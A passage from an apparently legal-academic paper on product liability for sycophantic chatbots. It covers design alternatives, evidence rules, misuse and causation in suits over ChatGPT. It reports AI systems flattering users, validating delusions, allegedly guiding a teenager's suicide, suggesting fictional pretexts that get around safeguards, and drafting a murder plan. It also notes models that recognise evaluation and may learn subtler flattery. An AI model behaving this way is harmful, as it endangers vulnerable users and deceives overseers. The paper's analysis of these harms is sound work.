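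Mohsin and colleagues published in 2026, so their work cannot by itself prove what OpenAI could have done in early 2025. Older work provides some of the missing evidence. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman built a detector for signs of sycophancy inside a reward model and used its output to adjust the reward. Choosing replies by the adjusted reward measurably reduced sycophancy in several open models.

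The evidence for changing raters' instructions is weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared groups of raters that differed in more than their instructions, and reversing the values in a written rubric had only a small effect. A plaintiff would do better to rely on a direct penalty.

### Fine-tuning on justified disagreement

Developers can also show a model examples of the behaviour they want. *A Few Bad Neurons* credits Wei and colleagues with a simple method that was public by 2024. They generated questions and answers in which the truth of a claim was unrelated to the user's opinion of it, then fine-tuned models on this data. Sycophancy fell significantly on prompts the models had not seen. The method needs no human raters, so a developer would struggle to argue that it was too expensive to try.

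The main danger is that a model trained to resist its user will also resist good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured these two kinds of resistance separately. When a model had answered correctly, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask, "Are you sure?" When it had answered wrongly, they supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

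They trained four small open models on pairs of better and worse replies. One version of the training taught the models only to resist pressure, while a joint version also taught them to accept evidence. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1, which gave up correct answers 70.5 per cent of the time on average before training.

| Questions | Giving in, pressure training only | Accepting evidence, pressure training only | Giving in, joint training | Accepting evidence, joint training |
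|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training Llama only to resist pressure made it much worse at accepting corrections in fact-checking and mathematics. Joint training, which targeted both behaviours, reversed most of that decline, though the model then gave in to pressure more often on mathematics. Across all four models and four sets of questions, joint training improved both behaviours in 9 of 16 combinations.

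This is the defence's best evidence that a less sycophantic model may be less useful. It also helps the plaintiff, because one version of the training often avoids the problem. The evidence is limited for both sides, because the tests involved short factual exchanges and the models had between three and eight billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model is likely to have.

### Adjusting the model's internal activations

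As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can compare the activations behind sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies and use the average difference to find the direction associated with sycophancy. An engineer can then shift the activations in the opposite direction while the model is running, without retraining it.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, are directions of this kind for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that an automated process can extract one from just a written description of the trait. Developers can use the vector to suppress the trait in a finished model or to monitor for it. They can also prevent the model from learning the trait by applying the vector during fine-tuning, which removes the pressure on the weights to shift in that direction.

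Vectors made for other purposes can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic and a judge, with a vector built specifically to reduce sycophancy. The best role vector achieved 68 per cent of that vector's effect on the model Gemma and 98 per cent on Qwen. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors on 16 factual questions, but that is a very small check, and the study did not test whether the models remained good at other tasks.

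Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off with this method as with training. The internal components that made their models give in to pressure overlapped heavily with those that made them accept evidence, so suppressing one tended to weaken the other. Separating the two mathematically brought modest gains that varied by model. A plaintiff injured in spring 2025 would struggle to base a case mainly on persona vectors. Similar steering methods existed by 2024, but it is unclear whether they would have worked in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

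### System prompts

A revised system prompt is the cheapest safer design and the easiest to call a design choice. OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's prompt within days of finding the April sycophancy problem, so it can hardly argue that the method was unavailable. But the *GPT-5 System Card* notes that prompts have a more limited effect than further training.

The wording of an instruction against sycophancy makes a large difference. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models and found that telling them not to be sycophantic brought moderate reductions and sometimes backfired. Telling them to consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. The extra reasoning would make each reply slower and more expensive.

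The results also depend on the model. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared four ways of reducing sycophancy, including step-by-step reasoning. The best single method cut it by 23 to 28 points in a Llama model, 27 to 34 in a Qwen model and 16 to 18 in a GPT model.

Prompts can cause problems of their own. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the April update had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". It is also unclear how well a prompt keeps working over weeks of conversation. OpenAI's safety training can weaken in long exchanges, and an instruction given only at the start may weaken too.

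### Tests that block a release

A release test prevents injuries only if the company withholds or repairs a model that fails. After the April update, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

OpenAI's testing has since become more relevant to the lawsuits. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* includes tests designed for users under 18 and mental health tests in which a simulated user puts pressure on the model. A test like this could have exposed the behaviour Brooks alleges, which developed over three weeks and would not show up in single-question tests. Such testing would delay releases somewhat, and a false alarm would occasionally hold back a good model.

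No one has measured how many injuries such tests prevent. The tests are also hard to use in a strict liability claim, because the jury compares finished products and testing is part of the company's conduct. The plaintiff can use a missing test to prove negligence, but for strict liability he should describe the model that would have passed it.

### Safeguards outside the model

The Raines base their alternative design mainly on requests ChatGPT already refused. Their *First Amended Complaint* quotes it refusing to reproduce the full text of a book because it was under copyright. They also say it refused to make an image of a famous person when Adam asked. They argue that OpenAI had working technology for blocking requests and chose not to use it for conversations about suicide.

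This is persuasive evidence of feasibility because no one has to speculate about what engineers might have built, though it is less conclusive than the Raines suggest. They say OpenAI ended conversations over copyright, but in their examples ChatGPT only declined a request, and after refusing to make the image it offered to help with something else. The examples show that OpenAI could have refused Adam's requests for information about methods, but not that it had a tested way to end a conversation.

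A request for a whole book is also easier to recognise than suicidal intent. According to the Raines, OpenAI's moderation software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages but gave his last photograph, which showed his preparations, a risk score of zero. OpenAI could cite that score as evidence that detection was unreliable. The Raines could reply that the software should have scored the photograph in light of the months of earlier flags.

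How a chatbot should respond after detecting suicidal thoughts is a separate problem. Ending the chat might leave a suicidal person alone in the middle of the night. In September 2025, a group of clinicians published a letter recommending that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying it is not human and directing the user to someone they trust or to the 988 crisis line. The Raines cite this letter to support their case, although the clinicians recommended redirection rather than a simple refusal. A jury would probably find redirection easier to accept as a reasonable design.

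OpenAI could also have staff review the most worrying conversations. More than a million users a week show signs of suicidal intent, and reviewing every case would be expensive and expose many private conversations to strangers. A plaintiff would therefore need to propose a narrower rule, such as review after repeated high-confidence flags.

Limiting memory addresses sycophancy more directly, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agree with users more when they have a profile of them. A company could leave memory off by default, or let it store users' dietary needs but not their beliefs and moods. Users would lose some convenience. OpenAI has acknowledged that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence of a broad increase.

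Age checks might have kept Adam off ChatGPT or put him under his parents' supervision. They would not have helped Allan Brooks or Alice Carrier, who were adults. Parental controls may not help much if they are easy to bypass, and the Raines cite a *Washington Post* reporter who got around OpenAI's in minutes. There seem to be no published measurements of how many injuries any of these safeguards prevent, so plaintiffs would have to rely on expert opinion.

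### Earlier versions, later versions and rivals

An existing model is more convincing than a proposal because it proves that the design can be built. The maker's own earlier version is the strongest evidence of feasibility. Someone injured by the April 2025 update could point to the previous GPT-4o, which OpenAI still had on its servers. The Raines instead point to the 2022 rule that ChatGPT was supposed to refuse self-harm content, though they still have to show that the old ChatGPT reliably followed it.

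Brooks and Alice Carrier were using GPT-4o after the rollback, so they need a different safer design to compare it with. If they point to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, weeks after Alice died, OpenAI will say that it was a new model that did not exist when they were hurt. The plaintiffs can answer that the relevant alternative is GPT-4o trained with a penalty for sycophancy, and that OpenAI already trained its models by scoring replies and rewarding the better ones.

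OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) allows a closer comparison, between two versions of GPT-5. It compares the default ChatGPT model of 15 August with the update OpenAI released on 3 October after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The first four rows of the table give the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules in difficult test conversations.

| Measure | August version | October version |
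|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Correct answers on a factual test | 46% | 44% |
| Wrong answers on the same factual test | 49% | 52% |

These figures show a large improvement in seven weeks, with a small loss of accuracy. They probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores were bound to be low. OpenAI warns that the scores do not represent ordinary use.

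A model can flatter people less in general and still handle a psychotic user badly. GPT-5 launched in August with a much lower sycophancy score than GPT-4o, yet the default model still failed nearly three-quarters of the hard conversations about delusions. Brooks would therefore need a comparator that did better with delusions, not just one with a good overall sycophancy score.

A competitor's product can show that a whole approach was feasible. *Operational Agency* (2026) discusses a Cruise self-driving car that tried to pull over after a collision. Two competitors, Waymo and Mobileye, had published safety plans under which their cars would stop instead. *Operational Agency* treats those plans as strong evidence that Cruise could have adopted a safer design.

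Rival chatbots offer similar evidence, since some models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests almost never agreed inappropriately. But most of the models tested were too recent to show what was possible in early 2025. The models in Cheng and colleagues' study often sided with users who were in the wrong, which suggests that sycophancy was then common across the industry. A company could argue that it did no worse than its competitors, which would help its case but not settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry did not supply them. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

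### Whether the jury hears about later fixes

Courts have long worried that companies will hesitate to fix a dangerous product if the fix can be used as evidence against them. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff therefore cannot prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning with evidence of later measures that would have made the injury less likely. A judge may admit that evidence for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it.

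California's rule against evidence of later safety improvements is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured when his vehicle fell into a canyon blamed its aluminium gearbox housing, a part the company later began making from malleable iron. The Supreme Court of California let the jury hear about the change, holding that the rule covers negligence but not strict liability. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer would not risk many more injuries and lawsuits just to keep evidence of one improvement out of court.

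That reasoning fits chatbot companies well, because they release new models every few months for commercial reasons and would continue to do so whatever the rule. The case for exclusion is stronger for candid public explanations like OpenAI's, which companies could easily stop publishing. But Rule 407 refers to measures, so even a federal judge might exclude the rollback but admit parts of OpenAI's account of what had gone wrong.

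The twelve coordinated suits are in California state court, where *Ault* would let the plaintiffs use GPT-5 and the October update to support strict liability. If the judge follows Judge Kuhl, decides that ChatGPT is not a product and allows only negligence, the plaintiffs can't rely on *Ault*. If both claims go to trial, the judge can admit the evidence and tell jurors to consider it only for strict liability. In Emily Lyons's federal case over Stein-Erik Soelberg, Rule 407 would apply instead.

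Rule 407 has limits that could help her and other federal plaintiffs. If OpenAI argues that a less sycophantic model was not feasible, they can offer GPT-5 as evidence that it was. OpenAI can avoid this by conceding feasibility, but then it gives up one of its main defences. The rule also covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's injury. The April 2025 rollback came after Adam Raine died but before Brooks's delusion began, so the rule would not exclude it in a case like Brooks's. Most federal courts don't apply the rule to changes made by other companies, so plaintiffs can still use rivals' models as comparators.

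### The defence's objections to a safer design

OpenAI can argue that training a model out of agreeing with users will make it cold and too quick to refuse. Ma and colleagues' results support part of this, since some of their models became worse at accepting corrections. The objection about coldness is easier to answer, because Cheng and colleagues found that tone made no significant difference, which suggests that a company can change what the model endorses without changing its tone.

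OpenAI also reduced needless refusals by training GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, whereas earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that this improved safety and made the models substantially more helpful overall. This weakens the Raines' demand for a return to flat refusals, but also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that safety requires such refusals.

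A more technical objection is that training may hide a behaviour without removing it. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 launch, accepts that forcing sycophancy to become subtler is a large short-term improvement, but raises the concern that a model penalised for obvious flattery will eventually learn flattery that people don't notice. Tests may miss it too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated.

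The fall of about 70 per cent in real conversations is a partial answer. Those users were not running a test, but an automated score that misses subtle flattery in training might also miss it in real use. The clinicians who read replies for OpenAI provide a better check, and they too found fewer bad answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The plaintiff only has to show that the alternative would have reduced the risk. A model that still praised a psychotic man's curiosity but stopped telling him his discoveries were real would be safer for him.

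Retraining can also have unexpected effects. When Ma and colleagues trained the model Qwen3 to resist pressure, it gave in more often on all four sets of questions. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is another example. But OpenAI regularly took this risk for other reasons. By its own account, it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year to May 2025. A company that retrains a model to make it more likeable cannot easily argue that retraining it to be safer is too dangerous. The sensible precaution is to test the retrained model before release and keep the old version if the new one is worse.

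The last objection is that a less agreeable chatbot is a different product. *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (Twerski and Henderson, 2009) distinguishes between whether a company could have sold a safer version and whether a whole category of product does more harm than good. It states that American courts have never imposed liability for a whole category. A plaintiff therefore cannot offer "no chatbot" as an alternative.

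Whether a plaintiff can point to a safer design depends on how narrowly the court defines the product category. A comment in the Third Restatement gives the example of a toy gun that fires hard pellets. Guns that fire soft pellets or water might be reasonable alternatives. But if buyers care enough about the realism of hard pellets, a court might compare the gun only with others that fire them, and then there is no safer alternative.

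OpenAI could argue that GPT-4o's devoted users wanted its particular personality and that GPT-5 was no substitute. The protests over GPT-4o's retirement give this some support. But OpenAI sold GPT-4o as a general assistant, and the *GPT-5 System Card* describes GPT-5's main chat model as its successor. Adam Raine began using GPT-4o for schoolwork, and Brooks asked it about pi. For them, a version that disagreed when they were wrong would have been the same product with a fault removed. The objection would be stronger for an app sold as an adoring companion, because constant approval is much of what its customers pay for.

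## Foreseeable misuse, the user's own part and causation

A plaintiff who can describe a safer design must still show that the unsafe one caused the injury. OpenAI denies causation in *Raine*, arguing that Adam Raine used ChatGPT in ways its rules forbade and that he had been suicidal for years before he first used it. The misuse argument is weaker than it sounds, but the causation argument based on his history may be OpenAI's best.

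### Designing for misuse

Courts expect manufacturers to allow for people standing on chairs and prying tins open with screwdrivers. In *Wright v. Stang Manufacturing Co.* (1997), a California appeals court wrote that a manufacturer must "foresee some degree of misuse and abuse" and take reasonable precautions. But under a comment to section 2 of the Third Restatement, sellers need not guard against every conceivable abuse of a product.

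In California, the plaintiff first offers evidence that the injury happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, and the defendant must then prove misuse, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a standard jury instruction with notes for judges. The defendant avoids strict liability entirely only if the misuse was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury. Misuse can still reduce the damages if it was one of several causes. If jurors put the loss at $10 million and assign 30 per cent of the fault to the user and the rest to the company, the company pays $7 million.

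The complete defence sometimes succeeds. In *Perez v. VAS* (2010), a man hurt by a rewinding machine lost because his unforeseeable use of it was the sole cause of his injury, according to the opinion published by Justia. A chatbot company would find it hard to prove that the user's conduct was the sole cause, because its product replied to everything the user wrote.

### Maynard v. Snap

The leading software case on misuse concerns Snapchat's Speed Filter, which was also at issue in *Lemmon*. One night in September 2015, Christal McGee drove into the back of Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 miles an hour and severely injured him. According to Maynard and his wife, she had just told her passengers that she wanted to reach 100 and post it on Snapchat.

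The Maynards sued Snap for negligent design. Snap replied that its terms of use forbade illegal uses and that it showed users a pop-up message reading "DO NOT Snap and drive". The trial court dismissed the claim, partly because McGee had disregarded both. An appeals court agreed with the result, holding that a manufacturer has no duty to design against deliberate and wrongful misuse by someone other than the victim.

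The Supreme Court of Georgia reversed that decision in *Maynard, et al. v. Snapchat, Inc* (2022). It held that Georgia has no blanket exception for deliberate misuse, and that the question is whether the manufacturer could reasonably foresee the risk. It relied on an earlier case about a woman who fell against a ski exercise machine that nobody was using. If a manufacturer can be liable for a machine that isn't in use, then classifying a use as misuse doesn't decide whether the manufacturer is liable.

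The Maynards alleged that Snap knew drivers were competing to pass 100 miles an hour, knew of at least one earlier crash and had designed the app to encourage such behaviour. The court listed Snap's warning among the facts suggesting that Snap foresaw the danger. It also noted that Snap keeps updating the app and so may have released new versions after learning how people used the filter. This point is stronger against a chatbot company, which updates its models often and receives everything its users write.

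Snap relied on *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), in which a driver making a FaceTime video call at highway speed crashed into the plaintiffs' car. A California appeals court ruled for Apple on both negligence and strict liability, reasoning that the iPhone had only made the accident possible and that nothing Apple did had induced the reckless driving. The Supreme Court of Georgia answered that the Maynards, unlike the plaintiffs in *Modisette*, alleged that the product encouraged dangerous driving.

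That contrast matters for sycophancy because many of the chatbot suits are in California, where *Modisette* is a precedent. A chatbot that was merely open when a user hurt himself resembles the iPhone, while one that praised his plan resembles the speed filter. Proving sycophancy largely means proving encouragement, so the allegation could help a plaintiff on causation even if the jury finds some other feature defective.

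Two Georgia judges dissented, arguing that manufacturers need to anticipate only lawful uses. In *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, Goldman complained that the majority had left the hardest question, whether McGee's crime broke the chain of causation, to other judges. The Court of Appeals of Georgia then answered that question in the Maynards' favour in *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc* (2023). It reasoned that a driver's wrongdoing does not excuse a manufacturer that had reasonable grounds to expect it, and that McGee herself had linked her speeding to the filter.

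In both rulings, the judges assumed the Maynards' allegations were true, so neither ruling establishes that the filter caused the crash. The Maynards sued only for negligence. Goldman objects that the Georgia judges treated a tool for speech like a physical product, and this objection is stronger for a chatbot.

### OpenAI's answer in Raine

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but wrote that his full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he began using it. OpenAI counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed him to seek help. Adam also told the chatbot that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, Carrier Management (2025) reports.

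The company also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by Futurism. Its terms restrict use by people under 18, forbid use for suicide or self-harm, and state that customers use ChatGPT "at your sole risk", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI pushes back in teen suicide lawsuit*.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of ignoring evidence that it had rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing. To show causation, the Raines rely mainly on the conversations, in which they say ChatGPT guided Adam through his method and offered to help him write a suicide note.

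The contract terms are the weakest part of OpenAI's answer. In *Greenman*, the Supreme Court of California refused to let manufacturers decide the extent of their own responsibility for defective products, which is what OpenAI attempts with its "sole risk" clause. A user's breach of the terms can also be foreseeable. Snap's terms did not defeat the claim in *Maynard*, although Maynard had not broken them. Adam had broken OpenAI's, so OpenAI can still argue that he shared the fault. Jurors would normally compare his conduct with that of a reasonably careful sixteen-year-old, and they might be reluctant to blame a suicidal boy for talking about suicide.

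### Confiding in a chatbot, and use by minors

OpenAI would struggle to deny that it expected people to confide in ChatGPT during a crisis, because it had written instructions for such conversations into the Model Spec before it launched GPT-4o. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company relied on a policy against using ChatGPT "for suicide or self-harm", but OpenAI evidently considered that use when it wrote the policy. ChatGPT's referrals to crisis resources are good evidence that it offered help, but they are equally good evidence that OpenAI foresaw users like Adam.

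Use by minors was just as predictable. Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, as many teenagers do, and its memory had allegedly recorded his age. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI with similar claims, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. An age limit in the terms might help the company's defence if it enforced the limit. Without an age check, the term mainly shows that the company knew children might sign up.

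Even when such a conversation was foreseeable, the plaintiff must still prove that the design was defective, for example because the model dropped its safety advice when the user objected. But OpenAI is unlikely to win either kind of case by arguing misuse alone.

### Fictional pretexts

The company has a better argument when a user lies to get past a safeguard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI says Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around ChatGPT's warnings. A common way to do this is to tell the chatbot that a question about suicide is for a story.

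Many novelists ask such questions, and a model that refused to answer any of them would be much less useful to writers. A company can therefore argue that it has to take most people at their word. The argument is strongest when the request comes at the start of a conversation and the model has no other information about the user.

The argument that a user got around the safeguards by claiming to write fiction is much weaker after months of messages about wanting to die. A person who had read those messages would not be reassured by the claim. A model that accepts it gives the user's latest message more weight than all his earlier ones, which looks a good deal like sycophancy. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT told Adam it could discuss suicide for a piece of writing. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI would be blaming him for using a way around its safeguards that its own product had offered.

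The effort a user makes to get around a safeguard should matter too. Workers often remove a machine guard that slows them down, and a jury may expect the manufacturer to plan for that. It is less likely to expect a guard that withstands a cutting torch. Adding one sentence to say that a request is for a short story is like lifting off the guard. Spending weeks testing elaborate prompts copied from a hacking forum is more like using the torch, and a company might reasonably call that misuse unforeseeable or at least assign the user most of the fault.

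### Planning violence against others

OpenAI faces several suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of them, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Law360 reported that the widow of a man killed in the shooting answered OpenAI's free speech defence in October. No ruling on the motion had appeared by early December 2026.

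Another woman, whom the gunman injured, has brought her own federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen of its affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

OpenAI's argument is a better answer to a claim that it should have called the police than to a design claim. Snap had never heard of Christal McGee, but the Georgia court asked whether Snap could foresee drivers like her. A court that followed *Maynard* would ask whether OpenAI could foresee that some users would plan violence. The Florida court doesn't have to follow *Maynard*, and even under *Maynard*'s reasoning the plaintiff must show that the design contributed to the attack. If ChatGPT only gave the gunman facts that he could have found in a library, the case resembles *Modisette*. The case would also reveal little about sycophancy, since answering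 a factual question is not the same as endorsing a plan.

Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is much closer to the subject. The plaintiff, a San Francisco woman, alleges that GPT-4o convinced her former boyfriend that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. When she urged him to see a professional, he replied that ChatGPT had rated him "a level 10 in sanity". ChatGPT also allegedly produced reports for him on their relationship, including one that gave him an integrity score of 96 per cent and gave her 26 per cent. He used the reports to harass her.

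Doe also has evidence that OpenAI knew about this particular man. She alleges that its safety system deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day. In November she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, never followed up. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with making bomb threats and with assault with a deadly weapon.

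OpenAI would find it hard to convince Doe's jury that it had no way of knowing. But these facts mostly concern how its staff handled an account, and her first claim is negligent entrustment, leaving something dangerous with a person known to be unfit to use it. She could win that claim without showing that GPT-4o was too agreeable. A suit from November 2026 also alleges both validation and practical help. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the plaintiff claims that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him.

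### Suicide and crime as superseding causes

A superseding cause is a later event so independent of the defendant's wrong that the law no longer holds the defendant responsible. Companies will argue that a shooting or a suicide is a superseding cause, because shooting someone is a deliberate act and suicide usually is too.

In California, a negligence defendant who blames someone else's later misconduct must prove, among other things, that a reasonable person would consider that conduct "a highly unusual or an extraordinary response to the situation" (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, 2025). Murder would usually fit that description, but it may be a less extraordinary response to months of messages confirming that one's mother is a would-be killer, which ChatGPT allegedly sent to Stein-Erik Soelberg. The Georgia rule leads to a similar result, because an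 intervening act excuses the defendant only if the defendant's own wrong did not trigger it.

The older law on suicide is less favorable to plaintiffs. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court reasoned that a defendant whose negligence leaves someone mentally ill and with an uncontrollable impulse to kill himself may be liable for the death, but that the suicide is an independent cause if the person understood the act and could have stopped himself. Many of the chatbot cases would depend on that distinction, which a psychiatrist would find difficult to apply to someone she had never met.

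A plaintiff can reply that this rule fits cases where suicide is a distant consequence of some other wrong, such as a car crash that leads to depression. OpenAI built safeguards to keep ChatGPT from contributing to suicides, so it would be odd to call a suicide an unexpected result of those safeguards failing. Conway accepted similar reasoning in *Garcia* when she held that the defendants owed a duty of care, but she was applying Florida law and ruling on unproven allegations.

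### The substantial factor standard

Even a foreseeable injury leads to liability only if the defect helped cause it. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend largely on causation.

In California, a defect counts as a cause if it was a substantial factor in the harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. Its notes quote a decision in which even "a very minor force that does cause harm" qualified. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, his loneliness and the people who allegedly ignored him therefore do not by themselves excuse OpenAI. In negligence cases, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) tells jurors that a defendant cannot avoid responsibility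 just because another condition or event was also a substantial factor.

The same evidence helps OpenAI on causation. A defect is normally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. In *Soule*, General Motors had evidence that the collision was violent enough to break the driver's ankles whatever the condition of the car, and the Supreme Court of California held that the company was entitled to have the jury instructed on this rule. A boy who had thought about suicide for years might have died in April 2025 even if he had never used ChatGPT, and OpenAI will use his history as General Motors used the force of the collision.

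Jurors have to decide what would have happened with a less agreeable ChatGPT, since the defect is the excess agreement and not the chatbot as a whole. A plaintiff whose son died after using ChatGPT must prove that he would probably have survived if it had been less agreeable. She need not prove that he would have been safe without any chatbot. But she loses if a less agreeable model would have left him just as isolated and he could have found the same information elsewhere, even if ChatGPT played a large part in his last months.

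The plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must rule for the defendant. She does not have to rule out every other explanation, and jurors may rely on their ordinary experience of how people behave. They may not need an expert to tell them that encouragement can influence a desperate person, but they will probably need one to explain how a psychotic illness develops.

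### General and specific causation

In cases about chemicals and drugs, lawyers usually separate general causation (whether the product can cause this type of injury) from specific causation (whether it caused this plaintiff's injury). A plaintiff suing over a chatbot has to establish both, whether or not the judge uses these terms.

On general causation, experiments have shown that sycophantic replies can change people's confidence and intentions, but neither experiments nor population studies have shown that they can cause psychosis or suicide. Plaintiffs will have to combine the experiments with case reports, chat logs and what psychiatrists know about how delusions respond to reinforcement. A judge might find that evidence enough for a claim that ChatGPT strengthened an existing delusion, but not for a claim that it made a healthy man psychotic. California's rule for toxic exposure helps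 here because it covers substances that prolonged or aggravated an illness as well as those that started it.

Good population data would still not settle an individual case. Suppose that, among 100,000 similar users, 10 would have a psychotic episode in a year with a safer model and 15 with a sycophantic one. On those figures alone, there is about a one-in-three chance that any one of the 15 would have avoided an episode with the safer model. Sycophancy would have to more than double the rate before the figures alone could make causation more likely than not. This calculation misses people who would have fallen ill anyway but did so sooner or more severely because of the chatbot. It also leaves out the evidence about the individual, which is extensive in these cases.

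### What chat logs can prove

Unlike most people hurt by a drug, a chatbot user often has a minute-by-minute record of what the product did to him. His log can show when he first mentioned a belief, whether he or the model introduced each new part of it, and what the model wrote when he expressed doubt. If the model suggested that he hide his plans from his family, and he agreed in his next message, the jury has evidence close to McGee's remark about posting on Snapchat.

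The log may help the defence just as much. It can show that the user was ill before the first conversation, that the model's replies urged him to see a doctor, or that he steered the model towards the answers he wanted. In an email that Doe quotes, her former boyfriend wrote that ChatGPT used to call him "metabolically broken" and that its answers had changed after "thousands of hours" of his input. Doe can use this as evidence that pressure from a user changed the model's answers, while OpenAI can use it as evidence that he was already convinced and worked hard to get answers that agreed with him.

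Totals taken from a log can mislead. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals means little without the total number of messages and what came after each referral. ChatGPT might have followed a crisis number with firm encouragement to call, or with an offer to keep the conversation private. The Raines' count of flagged messages has a similar weakness, because it measures how often Adam was in danger and not how ChatGPT responded. Jurors would learn more from a random sample of the exchanges about suicide, graded by clinicians who do not know which side hired them.

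Logs contain only what the user chose to type. They leave out sleep, drugs, family quarrels and anything he read elsewhere, and he may not mean everything he types. Some plaintiffs don't have the logs. Doe has the reports and emails her former boyfriend sent her, but no direct access to his conversations, which OpenAI holds. Someone hurt by another person's chatbot use will often lack the logs until discovery.

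### Replaying a transcript

Causation depends on what a safer model would have written, which the chat log doesn't show. An expert could investigate this by choosing one of the user's messages and loading the conversation up to that point into the version of the model he used, with the same system prompt and stored memories. She would generate the next reply 1,000 times, do the same with the safer model, and ask clinicians to grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

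Suppose the user asked whether he should stop telling his sister how he felt, and that the original model encourages him to stop in 620 of 1,000 runs and the safer model in 90 of 1,000 (invented figures). The gap is 53 percentage points, and with this many runs random variation would rarely move either rate by more than about three points. The harmful reply appeared in the real conversation, so the jury needs to know how often the safer model would have avoided it. Even if all 90 of the safer model's failures fell among the 620 cases in which the original failed, the assumption least favourable to the plaintiff, the safer model would have avoided the other 530, or 85 per cent.

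The replay shows both how typical the harmful reply was and whether the alternative design would have changed it. The expert should choose the messages by a rule set in advance, such as taking every message that OpenAI's software flagged for self-harm. If she picks only the worst replies in the log, some will have been bad by chance, and the defence can fairly object. She also needs the exact version of the model, which the company may no longer be running.

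The comparison becomes difficult at the user's next message, because he wrote it in response to the original model's reply and would have written something else if the safer model had told him to call his sister. If the expert keeps the original replies in the history, the safer model starts from a conversation in which the chatbot has already agreed with him many times, and it may perform worse than if it had handled the conversation from the beginning. If she replaces those replies but keeps the user's real messages, his messages will respond to replies that are no longer in the conversation.

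The user in the example might also have kept asking, as Allan Brooks did when he requested a reality check more than 50 times. Suppose the user repeats his question until he gets the answer he wants, and each attempt has the same independent chance of producing a harmful reply.

| | Original model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful reply to one message | 62% | 9% |
| Chance of at least one in ten attempts | Over 99.9% | 61% |

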